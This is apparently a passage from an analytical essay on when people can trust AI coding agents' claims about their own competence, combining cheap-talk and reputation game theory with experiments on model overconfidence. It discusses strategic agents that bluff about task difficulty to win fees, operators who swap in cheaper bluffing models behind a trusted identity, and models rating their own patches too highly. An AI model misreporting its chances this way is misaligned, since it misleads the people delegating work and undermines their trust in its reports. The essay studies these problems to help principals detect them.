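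A neutral mediator that deliberately garbles some messages can also help, since the agent has less reason to distort a report that may not get through. But Goltsman and colleagues prove that no such mediator can bring the engineer's expected loss below b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.2 that limit is 0.053, which is lower than the 0.061 she gets by asking directly but higher than the 0.040 she gets by handing over control. At b = 0.12 the mediator is almost no better than asking directly.

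The comparison also assumes that the engineer chooses the arrangement before the agent speaks. If she hands over control only when she lacks information, the agent has a reason to keep her uninformed. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with another version of Sally, who knows which of two jobs needs doing. If the firm knew too, it would hire her for that job, and she would get 2 and the firm 5. If it doesn't know, its best option is to make her a well-paid manager and let her choose, which gives each of them 3, so she would rather say nothing. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer, but it requires the firm to interpret everything she might say, even a refusal to answer, as naming one of the jobs, which Farrell and Rabin consider implausible.

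### Claims about which task the agent does better

An agent that earns the same fee from every task can't credibly say that it will succeed, but it may credibly say which of two tasks it would do better. Lipnowski and Ravid credit the idea to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who showed in 2010 that an adviser whose preferences don't depend on the facts can still convey something credible when the facts have more than one dimension. The adviser trades one dimension off against another, so praising one option counts against the others.

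Suppose the engineer has two tasks, each of which is equally likely to be easy (p = 0.9) or hard (p = 0.3), independently of the other. She asks the agent which one it would do better and delegates only that one. The agent names the easier task and picks at random if they are equally difficult. The task it names is easy unless both are hard, so it is easy 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds on it with probability

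0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The task the agent names has a chance of success above the principal's break-even chance of 70%, so she is right to delegate it. The other task has only a 45% chance, so she is right to keep it. The agent gets one task and one fee whichever it names, so it gains nothing by lying. If she also let it answer "both are easy" and delegated both tasks when it did, it would always give that answer.

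The engineer gains 0.5 over the two tasks, a quarter of what she would gain from fully truthful reports. Her share rises with larger batches. If she asks the agent to rank ten tasks from easiest to hardest, her best choice is to delegate the top four, which gets her about 66% of the value of truthful reports. With a hundred tasks, she should delegate the top 48, which gets her about 89%. She can't learn from the ranking how many tasks are easy, but in a large batch she can predict that number fairly well if she knows the overall proportion. She has to decide in advance how many tasks to delegate, so that the agent can't get more work by changing what it says.

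Lipnowski and Ravid analyze a seller in a similar position, who wants to sell a buyer any one of several products. If the products look equally good beforehand, the seller can do no better through talk than to tell the buyer which one is best. They also discuss a stockbroker who earns a fee on each trade and profits equally from purchases and sales. The broker can credibly tell a client whether to hold more or less than a certain amount of an asset, but cannot credibly advise the client to leave the portfolio alone.

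### Gaining credibility by saying less

An agent's comparison of two tasks is harder to believe when it gains more from one than from the other. If it gained twice as much from task B, it would name B regardless of difficulty. Lipnowski and Ravid show that such an agent can regain credibility by making its most profitable message less informative.

In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does, and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker considers the reforms equally likely to be good and will pass one only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. Full honesty would not be credible, because if the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. Suppose instead that it recommends the second reform whenever that reform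 is good and a third of the time when it is bad. That recommendation is then correct 3/4 of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing the second reform and passing neither. If the lawmaker follows it half the time, it is worth 1 to the think tank on average. Recommending the first reform is also worth 1, because the lawmaker always follows that recommendation, so the think tank has no reason to prefer one recommendation to the other.

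Their general theorem gives a condition under which this is possible. If, under some rule for releasing information, even the message that is worst for the sender gives it more than it would get with no communication, there is an equilibrium in which the sender gets what that worst message gives it. Messages that would give the sender more reveal too much in its favor, and making them less informative lowers their value to the same level.

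Suppose exactly one of the engineer's two tasks is easy and the agent gains twice as much from B as from A. It names B whenever B is easy and half the time when A is easy. When it names B, its chance of success on B is exactly 0.7, so she gains nothing by delegating it. When it names A, which happens a quarter of the time, A is certainly easy and she gains 2. The report is worth 0.5 to her on average, compared with 2 for an honest one, and all of that value comes from the cases where the agent names A, the task that is less profitable for it.

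### The objection from uncertain preferences

Comparative claims by a fee-collecting agent are credible only because the agent is exactly indifferent between its messages. Diehl and Kuzmics (2014) proved in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria when the sender's preferences are state-independent* that Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative equilibria disappear if the listener is even slightly uncertain about the sender's preferences, leaving only babbling equilibria. Barton extends the result to a broad class of models with a limited number of actions, including the think-tank example.

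In the two-task example, suppose the agent slightly prefers one task for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, perhaps because that task uses less computing, and the engineer doesn't know which one it prefers. Even a tiny preference leads the agent to name its favorite whether that task is easy or hard, so the engineer learns nothing about difficulty. She can't fix this by following the message that benefits the agent more less often, because the rate would have to offset the agent's preference exactly, and she doesn't know that preference.

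The objection has much less force against Crawford and Sobel's model. In that model, only an agent exactly on the boundary between two grades is indifferent, and all others strictly prefer to report their own grade. A small mistake about b moves the boundary slightly. If b were 0.13 instead of 0.12, the boundary would fall from 0.26 to 0.24.

Comparative claims can also remain informative if the agent cares a little about telling the truth. Diehl and Kuzmics found that a slight aversion to lying makes some informative equilibria robust to uncertainty about preferences, though it eliminates others. If what the sender counts as lying depends on how the listener interprets the message, this aversion may eliminate all informative equilibria.

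The two-task example shows how the rescue works. Suppose the agent pays a small cost whenever it names the harder task as the one it would do better, and its private preference is equally likely to favor either task. It then lies only when the preference outweighs the cost. If f is the proportion of occasions on which that happens, the agent succeeds on the task it names with probability

0.75 − 0.15f.

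This stays at or above 0.7 as long as f is at most one third, so the engineer can rely on the comparison even if the agent sometimes follows its private preferences instead of reporting honestly. Training that rewards success might give the agent a slight preference for tasks it can complete, which would have the same effect as a dislike of lying.

But concern for the principal's interests does not always help. Barton finds that empathy supports communication when the adviser wants to push the listener toward either of two extremes, like a broker who profits whether the client buys or sells. Empathy can prevent communication when an insurance salesperson chooses which of several increasingly comprehensive policies to recommend.

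Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games*, studied games with two possible states in which the sender's preferences depend slightly on which state is true. Most of the informative equilibria collapse, but at least one of those that are best for the sender always survives for some range of nearby preferences. In the think-tank example, the surviving equilibrium is the one described above, in which the think tank gets 1. It survives if the think tank cares slightly more about passing a reform when that reform is good, but not if its preferences lean slightly the other way.

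Listeners may also have information of their own. An engineer usually knows something about her code that the agent doesn't. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that a tiny amount of such private information sometimes lowers the most a sender can gain from talk and sometimes leaves it unchanged, though other informative equilibria may remain when it falls. According to Steg and colleagues, the sender's best informative equilibrium survives if some message reveals the truth completely. The think tank's recommendation of the first reform is such a message, because the think tank never recommends that reform when it is bad.

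There is some evidence that people have the mild honesty these arguments depend on. In an experiment on recommendations, Chung and Harbaugh found that most participants had a limited aversion to lying. They also conclude that telling decision-makers about an expert's incentives can improve communication, though it doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

A weak aversion to lying would do much less to make an agent honest about whether it can do a particular task. When the agent compares two tasks, it gets a fee either way, so the aversion only has to outweigh a slight preference for one of them. When only one task is on offer, the agent loses the whole fee if it admits it can't do the task. Its incentive to be honest would then have to outweigh that fee, whether the incentive came from its training or from a payment tied to accuracy.

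## Repeated delegation, honest agents and reputation

An agent might admit that it can't do a task, and turn down the fee, if training has made it honest or if failing would lose it enough future work. Arghal and colleagues include both possibilities in one model, which they call the Confidence Game.

In the game, an agent is either honest or strategic, and either able or less able. An able agent finds more of its tasks easy. Every agent knows p for its current task and reports "high" or "low". Honest agents report the truth, and strategic ones report whatever earns them the most fees over time. The engineer knows how common each type is but not which type she is dealing with. If she delegates, she sees whether the task succeeds and revises her opinion of the agent's honesty and ability. If she does the task herself, she can judge the agent only by its report, because she never finds out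 how it would have done.

### How many honest agents a "high" report needs

With only one task, every strategic agent says "high" as long as that wins the task, and the only agents that say "low" are honest ones with hard tasks. Let h be the share of agents that are honest, and suppose as before that half of all tasks are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3). The chance of success after a "high" report is then

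[0.9 + 0.3(1 − h)] / [1 + (1 − h)].

With h = 0.5, the "high" label covers every easy task and half of the hard ones, the same mix as under the inflation described earlier. The chance of success is therefore again exactly 0.7, the engineer's break-even point. A "high" report is worth acting on only if at least half of the agents are honest.

The required share depends on the mix of tasks and on p*. If s is the share of tasks that are easy, she needs

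h ≥ 1 − [s/(1 − s)] × [(0.9 − p*)/(p* − 0.3)].

If only 40% of tasks are easy, two thirds of agents must be honest. The required share is 80% if half of tasks are easy but a failure does enough extra damage to raise p* to 0.8. If two thirds or more are easy, she needs no honest agents, because delegating every task is already worthwhile.

When honest agents are too rare, she does every task herself, including the easy tasks that honest agents truthfully rate "high". Above the threshold, her average payoff is 5 + 2h, which rises from 6 when half the agents are honest to 7 when all are. A "high" report is informative only because honest agents turn down hard tasks. Strategic agents add no information, but they collect fees because honest agents make "high" reports informative.

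### Why strategic agents can't all tell the truth

A second task gives the agent something to lose. Arghal and colleagues analyze two rounds and suggest treating the second as representing all the agent's later work. For the numbers here, suppose that able agents find 80% of tasks easy, less able ones find 20% easy, and the two kinds are equally common.

Even with the prospect of later work, it can't be an equilibrium for strategic agents to be honest in the first round. If every agent told the truth, every "high" report would come from an easy task. One in ten easy tasks fails anyway, so the engineer would attribute any failure to bad luck and think no worse of the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore say "high" and collect the fee without hurting its reputation if it failed.

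Telling the truth about a hard task would also make the agent look less able. If everyone reported honestly, the engineer's estimate of the probability that the agent is able would rise from 50% to 80% after a "high" report and fall to 20% after a "low" one. An agent that truthfully reported "low" would therefore give up a fee today and also damage its reputation.

### What a failure costs the agent

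Now suppose that strategic agents bluff on every hard task, so they always say "high". If the engineer initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is honest, her opinion changes as follows:

| What she observes | Chance that the agent is honest | Chance of success if it says "high" next time |
|---|---|---|
| "High", then success | 75% | 0.82 |
| "High", then failure | 33% | 0.62 |
| "Low" | 100% | 0.90 |

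Even a success slightly lowers her estimate of the agent's honesty, because strategic agents say "high" more often than honest ones do. A "low" report convinces her that the agent is honest but lowers her estimate of its ability.

Here the agent keeps her trust after a success and loses it after a failure. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation fragile. In this example, reputations are fragile when the initial chance of honesty is between 50% and about 91%. Above 91% they are robust, meaning that the engineer would delegate again even after a failure. A strategic agent with a robust reputation bluffs on every hard task, however much it values later work, since one failure won't cost it any. (A language model that Arghal and colleagues put in this position bluffed less than that.)

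A reputation can also be exposed, meaning that the agent loses her trust once she acts on a "high" report, even if the task succeeds. This happens when able agents are rare. If only one agent in 20 is able, honest agents say "high" less than a quarter of the time, so a "high" report is itself evidence of a bluff. If she initially considers an agent 87% likely to be honest, her estimate falls to 76% after a success, which is too low for her to delegate again when so few agents are able.

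With a fragile reputation, an agent that bluffs on a hard task earns a fee now but has a 70% chance of failing and losing the next fee. It will therefore bluff every time if the current fee is worth more to it than 0.7 of the next one. An agent that values both fees equally will bluff every time. Reputation begins to restrain the agent only when the next fee is worth at least 1.43 times the current one to it. With an exposed reputation, an agent that bluffs is sure to lose the next fee, so it bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next.

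### Why more trust can mean more bluffing

A more patient agent with a fragile reputation still bluffs some of the time. If strategic agents never bluffed, the engineer would excuse every failure and bluffing would be free. If they always bluffed, a failure would cost them too much. The equilibrium lies in between, and the formulas that Arghal and colleagues derive give these rates for patient agents in the running example:

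| Honest agents | Hard tasks on which strategic agents bluff | Engineer's payoff on the first task | Her payoff if they always bluffed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 6.57 | 6.20 |
| 70% | 28% | 6.83 | 6.40 |
| 80% | 38% | 6.85 | 6.60 |
| 90% | 85% | 6.83 | 6.80 |
| 95% | 100% | 6.90 | 6.90 |

Once trust reaches about 71%, strategic agents bluff more as it rises. When more agents are honest, the engineer is more likely to blame a failure on bad luck, so strategic agents can bluff more often without losing her trust after a single failure. At 95% trust, concern for reputation no longer improves the reports.

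Below 71%, the rate moves the other way because a "low" report affects the agent's reputation for ability. When the engineer starts with less confidence in the agent's honesty, admitting that a task is hard keeps her trust only if the admission is strong evidence of honesty. For that to be true, strategic agents must rarely admit it, so they must bluff a lot.

Making the agent still more patient doesn't reduce these rates. In the range above 71%, the engineer is exactly indifferent about rehiring an agent that has failed once, and the more patient the agent is, the more often she rehires it. She forgives half of its failures if it values the current fee at 0.35 times the next one, and 90% if it values the current fee at 0.07 times the next one. The agent bluffs equally often in both cases.

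### When an agent would understate its chances

The engineer sees an outcome only if she delegates, so an agent might avoid a damaging failure by advising her not to. Arghal and colleagues compare their game with a 2015 model by Camara and Dupuis, in which an expert tends to advise against action because the audience then learns less about the expert's ability. That expert earns only through reputation, whereas a coding agent also loses a fee when it turns down work.

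For this reason, a strategic agent never gains by calling an easy task hard if the engineer delegates only after "high" reports. Under-reporting pays only if she reads the reports backwards, treating "low" as at least as good a sign of an easy task as "high". That would make sense only if agents as a whole said "high" at least as often on hard tasks as on easy ones. Honest agents do the opposite, so the strategic ones have to outweigh them. Their rate of saying "high" must be higher on hard tasks than on easy ones by at least

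h/(1 − h).

If 20% of agents are honest, the gap must be at least 25 percentage points. If 50% are honest, it must be 100 points, and above 50%, strategic agents cannot reverse the meaning of the reports however they behave. Under-reporting therefore requires honest agents to be a minority, whatever the fee, the reward or the cost of doing the task oneself.

In the equilibria that Arghal and colleagues find, strategic agents say "low" on every easy task and "high" on some of the hard ones. A software market seems unlikely to arrive at this convention. Farrell and Rabin argue that listeners start from the plain meaning of words, so customers would have to learn to hire the agents that say they will probably fail.

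### What the theorems assume

The results cover only some of the game's equilibria. Arghal and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on the past through the agent's current reputation, and they require able and less able strategic agents to follow the same reporting rule. They also exclude any last-round equilibrium if another would make both sides better off.

The claim that strategic agents can't all be honest in the first round depends on this last restriction. Without it, the engineer could refuse to rehire an agent that had said "high" but still be willing to hire one that had said "low", even though she and the agent that said "high" would both do better if she trusted it. With the right numbers, this refusal would exactly cancel the gain from bluffing. Both reports would then earn the agent the same amount, so it would have no reason to lie, but no reason to tell the truth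 either. In the last round, strategic agents can't all be honest, whatever the selection rule.

The engineer in the model also looks only one task ahead. She never delegates just to find out what an agent can do, although a customer who expected to use it for years might well try it on a few unimportant tasks first. And she knows the share of honest agents, which real customers have to guess. In the one-task case, if only 40% of agents are honest but a customer believes 60% are, she will act on "high" reports and average 5.8 per task, less than the 6 she would earn without the agent.

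### Checking whether the task was possible

The engineer in the Confidence Game judges an agent by whether its tasks succeed. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, find that this kind of check can't get experts to admit ignorance when they care mainly about appearing competent. In their model, a competent expert can tell whether a question is answerable and, if it is, knows the answer. An incompetent expert can't tell and never knows the answer.

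Suppose that 60% of experts are competent and 30% of questions are answerable. If every expert without an answer said "I don't know", about 51% of those who said it would be competent experts facing an unanswerable question. If one of them guesses instead and is right, the client concludes that the expert is certainly competent. If the guess is wrong, she learns only that the expert didn't know, which she would also have learned from "I don't know". Competent and incompetent experts are equally likely to guess wrong when they have no information, so her estimate that the expert is competent stays at 51%. Guessing can raise that estimate but not lower it, so every expert without an answer guesses.

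The outcome is different if the client later learns whether the question was answerable. Her estimate of the expert's competence, when experts are honest and she treats anyone who answers an impossible question as incompetent, is then:

| What the expert said | The question was answerable | The question was unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 100% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 60% |

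A competent expert without an answer knows that the question is impossible and can safely admit ignorance. An incompetent expert can't tell whether the question is answerable, so both guessing and admitting ignorance are risky. Guessing gives an expected rating of 30%, because 30% of questions are answerable. Saying "I don't know" gives a 70% chance of a 60% rating, or 42% on average, so incompetent experts admit ignorance too.

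If p_g is the share of competent experts, complete honesty is possible when the share of answerable questions is at most p_g/(1 + p_g), which is 37.5% here. Above that share, incompetent experts begin to guess. They guess half the time when half of the questions are answerable, and always guess when more than 62.5% are, so only competent experts ever say "I don't know". The client can make worse decisions when more questions are answerable, because the extra guesses make all answers less reliable.

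The experts must also care at least slightly about the client's decision. Otherwise, those who know the answer have no reason to give it, since the client checks only whether an answer existed. In their working paper of the same title, Backus and Little (2018) show that also checking the answers would solve this problem. With two equally likely answers, checking both raises the limit for complete honesty from 37.5% to about 55%.

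The result that checking answers is not enough depends on a restriction on the client's beliefs. She may not assume that a wrong guess came from an incompetent expert when a competent expert without an answer had the same reason to guess. If she could threaten to assume this anyway, checking answers would sometimes be enough. Backus and Little consider the threat not credible because nothing in the experts' incentives supports the assumption.

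For a coding agent, an unanswerable question might be a request to fix a bug that nobody can reproduce, or to connect to a service without the password. An engineer who judges agents only by whether they finish the work will treat an agent that reports the missing password the same as one that would have failed even with it. If she later checks whether the task was possible, she can give credit to the agent that reported the problem. Giving this credit helps her only if better agents are also better at recognizing impossible tasks.

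A check on difficulty would also help in the Confidence Game. Suppose 80% of agents are honest and the engineer learns, after delegating, whether the task was easy or hard for the agent. A "high" report on a hard task then shows that the agent is strategic, even if it succeeded, and she won't hire it again. An agent that says "low" keeps her trust. Truthful reporting on the first task is an equilibrium as long as the next fee is worth at least as much to the agent as the current one. If she instead sees only success or failure, even a very patient strategic agent bluffs on 38% of its hard tasks.

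She can rerun a copy of an AI agent on the same task to estimate how likely it was to succeed, which she could rarely do with a human contractor. In ten runs, the agent would succeed about nine times on an easy task and about three times on a hard one, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Reruns cost money, but she needs to do them only often enough that the agent doesn't gain by bluffing.

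### What an AI agent's record belongs to

*Synergy* (2026) argues that a persistent identity makes it possible to delegate based on track records instead of self-reported claims. Reputation can keep those claims accurate only if the agent that fails is the same one that later loses work. This is usually true of human contractors, but for software it depends on what the track record is attached to.

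An operator can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) cites earlier work showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between versions, so a service can drift without its users knowing. It adds that many systems store an agent's identity outside the model's weights, so it can carry over to a new model. With updates as frequent as Cursor's, an agent could change several times before a customer had seen enough results to judge one version.

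An old version's success rate is only indirect evidence about the new one. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether deployed agents keep to a defined identity, including after authorized changes. An agent could pass this test and still be worse at its job than the version it replaced, so the engineer would need a separate success rate for each version.

If a record carries over from one version of an agent to the next, the operator could also build trust with a careful version and then replace it with a cheaper one that bluffs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a related threat, in which an agent runs an altered or malicious model behind its registered identity. But if every version starts with a clean record, an operator that is about to retire a version loses little when that version bluffs.

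Thousands of customers may be using copies of the same model at once. In that case, h is better understood as the engineer's confidence that this one model reports honestly, because the copies aren't a population of separate agents, some honest and some not. What other customers learn about the model then applies to her copy too, at least if the operator gives every copy the same instructions.

Customers who pool their results can detect bluffing much faster than the two-round model suggests. Out of 20 tasks rated "high", an honest agent would complete 18 on average, while one that always said "high" would complete 12 if half of its tasks were easy. Even an agent with a strong reputation would soon lose it with results like that. If 80% of its tasks were easy, a bluffing agent would complete about 16 of the 20, which is above the break-even rate, so the engineer would be right to keep using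 it.

A copy of a model may have no later work to protect, because it stops running when the session ends, but the company that collects the fees does. Reputation can therefore affect what the copy says only if the company considers it when training the model, writing its instructions or deciding which version to release. If the company trains the model to win each task separately, the model has the same incentives as an agent that will never be hired again, even if the company depends on repeat customers.

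Reputation is weakest when the operator can abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. Suppose an agent has a fragile reputation and its operator can buy a new identity, which customers trust as much as the old one, for 20% of the value of the next fee. A failed bluff then costs the operator that 20% instead of the whole fee. The agent will bluff on every hard task if the current fee is worth more than 0.14 times the next one, whereas the threshold is 0.7 when the operator can't buy a new identity. Customers could distrust every newcomer, but that would also shut out new agents that are honest.

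*Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation alone may fail to discipline an AI agent when identities are cheap to replace, and that one owner can run several identities at once to manipulate ratings. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that older reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address the replacement of an agent's code, so they offer limited help. *Tempting the Agent* suggests that customers may not need to know exactly who is behind an agent if misconduct leads to exclusion, legal liability or a substantial cost of re-entry.

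## How well language models judge their own competence

An agent with no reason to exaggerate can still mislead the engineer if it doesn't know how likely it is to succeed. Researchers test this by asking language models to predict their success when they gain nothing from a high estimate, and then running the tasks. (Models may answer differently when the estimate decides whether anyone uses them.) In most of these experiments the models are overconfident, and on realistic coding work they can tell which tasks they will complete only slightly better than chance. A principal with a record of past results can correct the overconfidence fairly easily, but a model's poor ability to tell these tasks apart is much harder to fix.

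### What the usual scores measure

Most experiments report two scores besides AUROC, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar size and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

The table shows these scores for the reports in the engineer's first example, where half of her tasks are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3). The last column assumes she has learned how often tasks with each rating succeed.

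| Agent's report | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Her payoff at face value | Her payoff after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| "95%" on easy tasks, "75%" on hard ones | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 5 | 7 |
| "90%" on easy tasks, "30%" on hard ones | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 7 | 7 |

The constant report gets a slightly better Brier score than the overconfident one, even though only the overconfident one can help her choose between tasks.

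Coding agents sometimes give nearly the same estimate for different tasks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how many minutes a programming task would take them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 happened to work for about that long, so its average prediction of 99 minutes was close to its actual average of 85. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Runtime forecasts from the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also tended to be too high.

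### Predictions before the work starts

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues reported predictions by Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers told each model to estimate its chance of solving a task, but not to attempt it, and warned that a failure after a confident prediction would have very serious consequences. They then had the model attempt the task in a separate session.

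Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success. The Claude models were a partial exception. The more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would solve, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its prediction, so the experiment measures something like a snap judgment.

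Results from late 2026 show the same overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

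Research mathematics gives a more extreme case. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. In August 2026 it gave a probability for each, and over the next few weeks it tried to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained:

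| Stated chance | Problems | Mean prediction | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's predictions implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. Its AUROC was still 0.71. Someone who could have the model try only 17 problems would have done well to choose the 17 it rated at 75% or higher. It solved 4 of those (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%).

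That AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of closely related problems, so they aren't fully independent. The list also left out every problem the model rated below 50%, and the model might do better at ranking a list that included hopeless problems. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly complete proof. For example, it reduced the problem it had rated 90% to a set of inequalities that it then couldn't prove.

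### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models' confidence becomes more realistic after they fail. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Half the tasks were within the model's ability. They ran 512 series and showed each model its earlier decisions, code and results.

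Since half of the tasks are feasible, a model's average profit per contract is

½ × (share of feasible tasks accepted − share of infeasible tasks accepted).

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, as does declining everything. Perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost nothing. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even though it could complete only half of the contracts it was offered.

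Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. It could already rank them to some extent, but at first it accepted so many that the ranking hardly mattered. For example, if a model goes from accepting every task to accepting 70% of the feasible ones and 30% of the infeasible ones, its average profit rises from 0 to 20 cents without any change in how it ranks them.

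The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the confidence threshold that best explained which contracts a model accepted. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions, which were also consistent with maximizing expected utility with some risk aversion. The models did poorly mainly because their estimates were too high. The fit between estimates and decisions is also some evidence that the stated estimates reflect whatever guides the models' choices. However, each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may simply have made the decision match the estimate.

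Telling an agent to accept only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success may therefore not protect the engineer. If the agent sincerely rates her hard tasks at 75%, it can follow that instruction exactly and still accept all of them.

### Predictions during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent to predict its own success better as it worked, because it knows more after reading the code and starting on a solution than when it has seen only the request. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call (a command the agent runs).

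All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they would complete, then fell below its starting level as they slowly became confident on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models with hidden reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

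Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, separated the agent doing the work from the one judging it, but used the same underlying model for both. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. The judging agent could read the code but not run it. It gave an estimate before the work started, or after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), or after an instruction to look for bugs in that patch. The results, published in February 2026, include 95% confidence intervals for most of the AUROC values:

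| Model (actual success rate) | When it judged | Mean prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 |
| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
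| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The models are clearly overconfident. Their ability to tell successes from failures is hard to distinguish from chance, since nearly all the intervals include 0.5 or start there. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after seeing the patch. None of these differences is statistically significant, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped.

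Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the working agent was a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its run. The judging agents became less confident as the run went on. Opus 4.5's mean estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its true success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Opus 4.5's, but it fell about as much in runs that would succeed as in runs that would fail. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

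The Sonnet models' confidence rose instead, possibly because they were judging work they were still doing, while here a fresh copy was reading an unfinished attempt it hadn't made. In both experiments, a change in confidence was a poor predictor of whether the task would succeed, so stopping a run because the estimate had fallen would have been about as likely to end a good run as a bad one.

Some newer models overestimate their own performance, while others usually underestimate it. In *AgentTime*, published in October 2026, agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself above 90% when the true score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.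 But on one especially difficult program, both Sol and Opus 5 detected that the work had gone badly and still estimated around 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

### Why a finished patch can mislead

A patch that looks sensible gives the judging agent something concrete to approve of and can distract it from what made the task difficult. One of the 100 tasks involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the agent put the chance of success at 45% because the solution depended on an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch with neat, plausible code, but the patch failed.

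The standard reviewers mostly looked for reasons to think a patch was right. In another task, the patch added a missing identifier to a list of data fields, and the reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct because the change was small and matched the surrounding code. A reviewer told to look for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

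The judge also runs on the same model as the author, so both have the same gaps in knowledge. If such a gap led the author to use the wrong name for the browser setting, the judge will probably miss the error. These gaps would produce confident reviews of bad patches even if the model had no bias in favor of its own work.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which may partly reflect GPT's higher success rate. Both were also overconfident about each other's patches, so self-preference can't explain the overconfidence.

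A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. When asked before the work started whether a task would succeed, all three models gave the same answer in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared answers were correct. When they looked for bugs first, they agreed less often, in 44% of cases, but 38% of their shared answers were correct.

### Asking for bugs and correcting the numbers

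Looking for bugs before giving a probability reduced calibration error for all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

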